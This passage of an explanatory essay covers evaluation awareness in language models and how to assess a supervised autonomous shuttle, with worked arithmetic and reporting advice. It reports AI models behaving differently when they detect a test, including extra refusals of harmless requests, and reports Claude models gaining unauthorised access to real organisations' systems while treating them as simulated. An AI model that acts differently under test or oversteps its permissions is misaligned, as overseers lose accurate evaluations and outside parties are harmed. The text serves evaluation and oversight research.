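According to Ferrara, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could identify tests better than chance, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

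Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal distinction between tests and real use in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt suggested that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two, and used that difference as a probe to score how test-like the model's activity was on new prompts. The probe separated real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUC above 0.7 in at least one layer of every model.

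The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 outputs from each model on the honesty test and had another model judge whether they showed any awareness of a test. For the model with the highest rate, the judge found some sign in 6.1 per cent of outputs, nearly all of them weak or ambiguous. A prompt's probe score also poorly predicted whether the output mentioned a test. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the "test" side made them mention tests more often, but the experiment did not measure whether they became more honest.

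A different kind of experiment estimates g. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave four models the same harmful and harmless requests in six languages, changing only a short note before each request. One note stated openly that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. It raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9 points, compared with a note describing ordinary use. So the note made the models more cautious overall, but mostly where caution was appropriate.

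This measures how the models reacted to an announcement, and they did not have to detect the test themselves. Suppose a model believes it is being tested in 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations, and reacts to that belief as strongly as these models reacted to the announcement. Its refusal rate for harmful requests would then be (0.8 − 0.2) × 13.8, or about 8 points, higher in tests than in use. The real figure could be smaller, since an open announcement is the strongest signal the experiment used.

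Testers can try to lower d₁ by removing the signs of a test, but this may have little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured whether rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, made 35 open models worse at identifying tests. The largest fall in AUC was 0.10, and for many models the AUC changed by less than 0.03.

### How the wording of the prompt changes the score

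Another weakness of probes is that someone has to write the prompts that announce a test, and there are many ways to word them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use. He paired every test wording with every ordinary-use wording around identical task text, which gave 36 probes per model.

Two earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of tests. Noël could get either answer from the same four models, which belong to one family and have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, by changing the wording. One pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between probe score and model size, and another gave −0.82, although both pairs announced the test in the same words and differed only in how they described ordinary use. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative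 one. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend largely reappeared when Noël split the test items in half and scored each half separately.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Noël also calculated how reliably the probes could compare models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of wordings, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54.

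The test items and real requests in Noël's dataset also differ in style. A probe built to contain no information about testing still reproduced much of the published scores, presumably by picking up the style. Heidari and colleagues' probes did better than random directions, but a probe that responded to the style of exam questions could do the same. Their results are therefore better evidence that models represent some difference between these tests and these conversations than that they represent testing itself. Noël criticizes the probes and doesn't claim that models are unaware of tests.

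### When belief in a test makes conduct worse

Volkswagen's cars and the models that refused more requests both did better when they detected a test, but the opposite also happens. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

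The model in the most serious incident had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to a separate copy of the model, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its written reasoning at only 1 per cent of its steps, and it usually described its surroundings as simulated.

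To test whether the model acted badly because it believed nothing real was at stake, Anthropic reran it from points in the record with edited evidence. Adding signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to say they might be, but didn't significantly change what it did. It gave up its plan only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the target was real, and even then, in some reruns, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. If so, its stated belief was partly an excuse for its conduct and not the cause.

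The framing had a clearer effect on a second model. It backed off in every rerun when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning asserting that its surroundings were real, and in none when the sentence asserted that they were simulated. A third model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further signs of reality did not change its behaviour, but it largely stopped when given a notice that it had no permission. A tester who varied only the signs of reality would have missed the effect of this notice.

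A simulated test can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in use. Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and found that two newer models took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that their environment was simulated. The models were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for real settings. The original incidents are still a reason not to dismiss such results, because in those the models mistook a real setting for a simulation, which means d₂ in the formula above was not zero.

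### Checks a tester can run

The assessor should first check whether the version under test is the one people will use. Ferrara recounts that Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard in April 2025, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version to the public. For the shuttle, the assessor should compare the software version, settings and active safety systems on the test day with those in ordinary service.

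The second way to check is to **vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same**. Researchers did this with a diesel car in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019). They drove it through the official European test cycle and two altered versions, keeping the speed within 15 km/h of the official one. They had set a limit in advance on how much such small changes could reasonably alter the emissions. One altered drive changed the nitrogen oxides by about 24 milligrams per kilometre, well within the limit. The other raised them by 404 milligrams per kilometre, to 3.24 times the level in the official cycle, which exceeded the limit.

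An assessor could drive the shuttle towards the same crate from the same distance, at the same speed and time of day, first between the track's white lines and then on plain tarmac. If the shuttle stops only between the lines, the model is responding to the lines. Another run should have the lines but no crate, since a shuttle that brakes there has learned to associate the track with a crate. The assessor should change one sign of a test at a time and then several together, because the model's behaviour may change only when signs are combined.

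Noël's results are a reason to repeat the comparison with different versions of each sign. With a language model, this means writing many announcements of a test and many descriptions of ordinary use, and reporting the result for each pair as well as the average. With the shuttle, it means using lines of different widths and colours, and more than one track. Twenty runs on one track can't show whether the result depends on that track, just as twenty questions with one wording can't show whether it depends on the wording.

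The third check is to **compare the test with records of real use** on similar tasks, as the West Virginia researchers did on the road. If the shuttle detects crates at 12 metres on the track and at 9 metres in the business park, the cause may be shade from the trees. The assessor can limit the comparison to runs in similar light and at similar speeds, or feed recordings from the business park to the model as a test. Using recordings removes most of the signs that someone staged the scene, but it has the limits of any replay.

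When a model writes out its reasoning, testers can also search it for remarks about being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared hints in users' messages with hints in the output of software tools, and a judge flagged runs in which the reasoning treated the task as an evaluation. The rate stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Dropping the flagged runs barely changed the main result, as no model's difference between the two kinds of hint shrank by more than 0.002. This check takes little effort and is worth copying, but it can't find awareness that a model never expresses. Heidari and colleagues found that models' internal activity can distinguish tests even when the outputs don't mention them.

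### Why agreement is evidence but not proof

If the shuttle does equally well on the track and in the business park, that is a good reason to trust the track results, because a machine that behaved differently when tested would probably have done worse in one of the two places. But it isn't proof, because outputs in a sample of conditions don't uniquely identify the disposition that produced them, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out.

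The diesel experiment shows how a single altered test can mislead. If the researchers had stopped after the first altered drive, they would have found close agreement with the official test and might have cleared the car. The second drive was also only slightly altered, but it revealed the difference. Likewise, an assessor who varies the white lines and finds no effect still does not know whether varying the cones would have one.

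The track and business park scores can also agree because two differences cancel out. The model might brake more readily on the track because of the lines, while brighter light in the business park makes crates easier to detect there. The scores would then match until the light dimmed in winter. Both settings may also share a cue that affects the model's behavior. If the business park records come from weeks when engineers had fitted extra sensors to the shuttle, and the track runs used the same sensors, the comparison can't show how the model behaves without them.

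Tests can miss rare failures even when the settings are well chosen. If the shuttle stops for all 300 crates on the track and all 300 in the business park, its true failure rate in the business park could still be about 1 per cent. At ten hazards a day, that would mean an average of one miss every ten days.

Matching results should reassure an assessor more if the comparison was likely to expose a difference. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the shuttle behaves differently under test, and that the comparison would reveal this fault 70 per cent of the time. Assume also that a shuttle without the fault always gives matching results. After a match, the chance of the fault falls to 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9), or about 3 per cent. If the comparison would reveal the fault only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

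## A worked assessment with numbers

After measuring the driving model, the operator and the effect of testing on each, an assessor has to combine the results. The shuttle figures below are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real shuttle.

Suppose the shuttle meets 1,000 hazards in the business park. Of these, 800 are easy, such as pedestrians in daylight, and 200 are hard, such as dark crates at dusk. The assessor has scored the model on all of them without human help, and has scored the operator on the same hazards as the operator drove without the model.

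| | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number met | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Model misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Operator misses when driving alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The share that the model handles alone, m, is therefore 0.90, and the operator's solo rate is also 0.90.

### Two checks that fail together

If the model and the operator failed independently, they would both miss a tenth of a tenth of the hazards, or 10 in 1,000. They actually both miss 40. The operator catches all 20 of the easy hazards that the model misses but only 40 of the 80 hard ones, so the catch rate c is 60 out of 100, or 0.60.

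In this calculation, the operator is no worse at spotting hazards than in the solo test. But 80 per cent of the hazards in the solo test were easy to spot, whereas 80 per cent of the model's failures are hard to spot.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a general formula for this. They were studying radiologists whose software marks suspicious features on mammograms. In simplified notation:

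P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the person. For the shuttle it is 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.03, so this overlap accounts for 30 of the 40 failures. If the operator were especially good at handling the hazards the model fails on, the covariance would be negative and the shuttle would fail fewer than 10 times.

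Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this is possible in theory for programs that teams write by different methods. However, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for any program, just as darkness makes crates hard for both cameras and people to see.

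An overlap as large as the shuttle's is realistic. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between a person and a model being right about the same image was 0.26 to 0.34, a range that includes the 0.33 calculated from the shuttle's figures. The correlation between two models was 0.66 to 0.84. If the company replaced the operator with a second model that also missed 100 hazards, correlations that high would mean 69 to 86 shared misses in 1,000. Judging images differs from driving, so this is only a rough guide, but it's a reason to doubt that a second model would be as good a check as a person.

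The assessor could not have worked out the 40 from the model's and operator's individual scores, even with easy and hard hazards listed separately. The model misses 80 of the 200 hard hazards and the operator misses 100, so the number that both miss could be anything from 0 to 80. Someone has to compare their results hazard by hazard.

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit of this kind for hospitals considering a language model as a second opinion. Clinicians record their diagnosis before they see the model's, and evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same cases, then sort the cases by who was wrong. Sorting the shuttle's hazards the same way gives 840 that both the model and the operator handle, 60 that only the model misses, 60 that only the operator misses, and 40 that both miss.

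Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example limit, that a hospital should not go ahead if shared errors exceed 1.2 times what independence predicts. For the shuttle, that limit would be 12 in 1,000. The shuttle has 40 shared failures in 1,000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 30 to 54, so it clearly fails. Showing that a pair passes is much harder. With the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits of 20,000. The limit tests the assumption of independence, not whether the service is safe enough, and the company might reasonably accept 40 failures in 1,000 if it knew that was the figure.

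The example assumes that the operator watches the road as well when supervising the model as when driving. Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with people using the model, because working together can change how well they do. They cite a trial in which Qazi and colleagues gave physicians incorrect recommendations from a language model. The physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. If supervising lowered the operator's catch rate by 15 percentage points, c would be 0.45 and the shuttle would fail on 55 hazards.

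### What an announced test would show

Now suppose the company tells the operator that an inspector will stage hazards on Tuesday. The operator watches the road intently and catches 95 of the model's 100 failures, so the test shows 5 system failures per 1,000 hazards. If the model also does better under test and misses only 30 hazards, and the operator still catches 95 percent of its failures, the test shows 1.5 system failures per 1,000.

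| How the assessor gets the figure | m | c | System failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two solo failure rates | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Runs an announced test that changes only the operator | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Runs an announced test that changes both | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Counts failures in ordinary service | 0.90 | 0.60 | 40 |

A regulator who allowed up to 10 failures would approve the shuttle on any of these figures except the true one. The announced test that changes both parts understates the failures by a factor of nearly 27.

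A 35-point rise in the shuttle's catch rate from an announcement is high but within the range found in the nearest evidence, a study of hand hygiene in a Taiwanese hospital. In *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared open with secret observation of staff, using two groups of observers with nearly identical training. They matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, time and place. Staff cleaned their hands on 78 per cent of occasions when they knew someone was watching and on 55 per cent when they didn't. The gap was 11 points in intensive care units and 41 points in outpatient clinics.

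Open observation also ranked the staff wrongly. Nurses seemed better than physicians, by 84 per cent to 68, but secret observers found 54 per cent for nurses and 57 for physicians. Projected threats can at least rank airport screeners, but the hospital's figures suggest that an announced test may not rank people correctly, because some react to it more than others.

The assessor may want to know how much of the error comes from the operator and how much from the model. Subtracting gives an answer that depends on the order. If the operator's extra alertness is counted first, it removes 35 of the 40 failures and the model's improvement removes another 3.5. If the model's improvement is counted first, it removes 28 and the operator's alertness removes 10.5. Ratios avoid this problem because the number of failures is 1,000 × (1 − m) × (1 − c). In either order, the operator's alertness divides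 the failures by 8 and the model's improvement divides them by about 3.3. This holds as long as the hazards the model still misses are as easy for the operator to catch as the ones the model no longer misses.

### Sorting the discrepancies

The mistake is multiplying the model's and the operator's solo scores, which predicts 10 failures when there are 40. Both scores are correct, and no mask, mimic or fink is involved. Scoring the model and the operator on the same hazards reveals the error.

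The model misses 100 hazards, but the shuttle fails on only 40 because the operator's 60 rescues **mask** the model's other failures. They also **mimic** the performance of a model that handles 960 hazards. On a closed course with the operator's brake pedal disconnected, the shuttle would hit about 100 foam obstacles in 1,000 runs.

The announcement acts as a **reverse fink** on the operator. The assessor can detect this effect by staging the same failures on unannounced shifts, matched to the announced ones by hour, route and weather, much as Wu and colleagues matched their observations. About 25 staged failures on each kind of shift would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 0.95 against 0.60.

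The model's rise from 0.90 to 0.97 could have more than one cause. If engineers fitted an extra sensor for the inspection, the test gave the vehicle an ability it lacks in service, which is again a reverse fink. Comparing the equipment and settings with those used on an ordinary day would reveal the change. If the model is responding to the test track's white lines, its behaviour mimics a response to the crate, and only a run on plain tarmac would expose the fault.

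### How changes in the service alter the figures

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that a detection rate applies only to the environment in which its users expect to operate. In the business park, the shuttle fails on none of the easy hazards and a fifth of the hard ones. It would fail on 20 in 1,000 hazards if only 10 per cent were hard, and on 60 if 30 per cent were. Strigini and colleagues use the same method to predict a clinic's results from a trial with a higher proportion of difficult cases. They warn that a large change in the mixture may also change how people behave, which the calculation leaves out.

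A software update can make the shuttle fail on more hazards even if the model misses fewer. Suppose an update fixes all 20 easy misses but adds 10 hard ones. The model now misses 90 hazards instead of 100, so m rises to 0.91. But the operator catches only half of the hard misses, so the shuttle fails on 45 hazards instead of 40. An assessor who assumed c was still 0.60 would predict 36 failures.

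Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found the same effect in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a neural network as it learned to drive and paired each with the same automatic monitor, which braked when its laser sensor detected a likely collision. In tests with extra vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it, because the monitor prevented 75 per cent of the second version's crashes and only 60 per cent of the fifth's. Averaged over all traffic conditions, assuming that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have understated the fifth version's crash rate by 39 per cent.

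The simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, so these percentages may not apply to a mature vehicle. But the monitor was a program that could not get bored, so the fall in its catch rate must have come from the kinds of failure it faced. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that human supervisors also find it harder to keep a vehicle safe as its software matures.

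A different shift pattern can change both the operator and the hazards. If the company extends the service into the night and 30 per cent of hazards become hard, the shuttle will fail on 60 in 1,000 hazards even if the operator is as rested as before. Fatigue would raise the failure rate further.

Fewer operators per vehicle would have a larger effect. Suppose one person supervises two shuttles by video and can watch only one at a time. Half of the model's failures would happen on the screen they weren't watching, so c would be at most about 0.30 and each shuttle would fail on at least 70 hazards in 1,000. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when agents advise cars that request help, but nobody could watch 43 shuttles and brake in time.

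### The report

Companies do not always publish the figures outsiders need to distinguish what a machine does from what the people assisting it do. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their self-driving cars, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). An assessor's report on the shuttle should therefore give separate findings for the machine, the operator and the system.

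*Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), a standard from the safety organisation UL, assumes that vehicles operate without human supervision, so it does not directly cover a shuttle with a standby operator. But UL says the standard also requires the safety argument to cover each software update as well as the initial vehicle, and that requirement is worth adopting.

Koopman and Osyk want the safety case for a supervised road test to show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor manages failures adequately, and that the failures are ones people can supervise. The shuttle is weakest on the last point, because most of its model's failures involve hazards that are also hard for people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly makes effectiveness depend on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them,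 and whether the available interventions work.

The assessor also has to state in the report what the announced test was for, and can borrow a rule from hospitals. The 2022 update of *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene* advises against using open observation to measure how often staff clean their hands in routine care, but accepts it for checking their technique. Likewise, an announced test can show that the operator is able to brake in time, but it can't be used to estimate the catch rate.

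With further invented details, the report might read:

- *Scope.* The findings apply to software version 4.2 on the business park route, with one operator aboard on four-hour shifts that include dusk. They assume that 80 per cent of hazards are easy and 20 per cent are hard, as defined in the attached list.
- *Machine.* With nobody else braking, the model handles 900 hazards in 1,000 (95 per cent interval 880 to 917). It handles 97.5 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones. This finding does not support running the shuttle without an operator.
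- *Operator.* With this model driving and no sign of a test, the operator catches 60 of the model's 100 failures (interval 50 to 69). These include all 20 easy hazards and 40 of the 80 hard ones.
- *System.* The shuttle fails on 40 hazards in 1,000 (interval 30 to 54), all of them hard. Multiplying the separate failure rates of the model and the operator gives 10, which is wrong because they tend to miss the same hazards.
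- *Conditions for the operator's cover.* The operator is watching the road, has no duties to passengers and has at least three seconds to brake after the hazard comes into view. The brake pedal overrides the model. Even under these conditions, the operator catches only half of the hard hazards that the model misses.
- *Evidence that testing did not alter the operator.* The catch rate comes from failures staged on randomly chosen, unannounced shifts. Operators watched the road for 66 per cent of the time on those shifts and 65 per cent on shifts without staged failures. In an announced test they caught 95 per cent of failures. The assessor used that result only to confirm that they could reach the pedal in time.
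- *Evidence that testing did not alter the machine.* The software, settings and sensors matched those in service. The model handled 97 per cent of hazards between the track's white lines, but 90 per cent on plain tarmac and 90 per cent in recordings from the business park. The assessor therefore rejected the result from between the lines.
- *Changes that void the findings.* New software or sensors void all three findings, including the operator's, because the operator may face different failures. A different shift pattern voids the operator and system findings, and also the machine's overall score if the mixture of hazards changes. Having fewer operators per vehicle voids the operator and system findings but not the machine's. After any of these changes, the company must not quote a voided figure until an assessor has measured it again.
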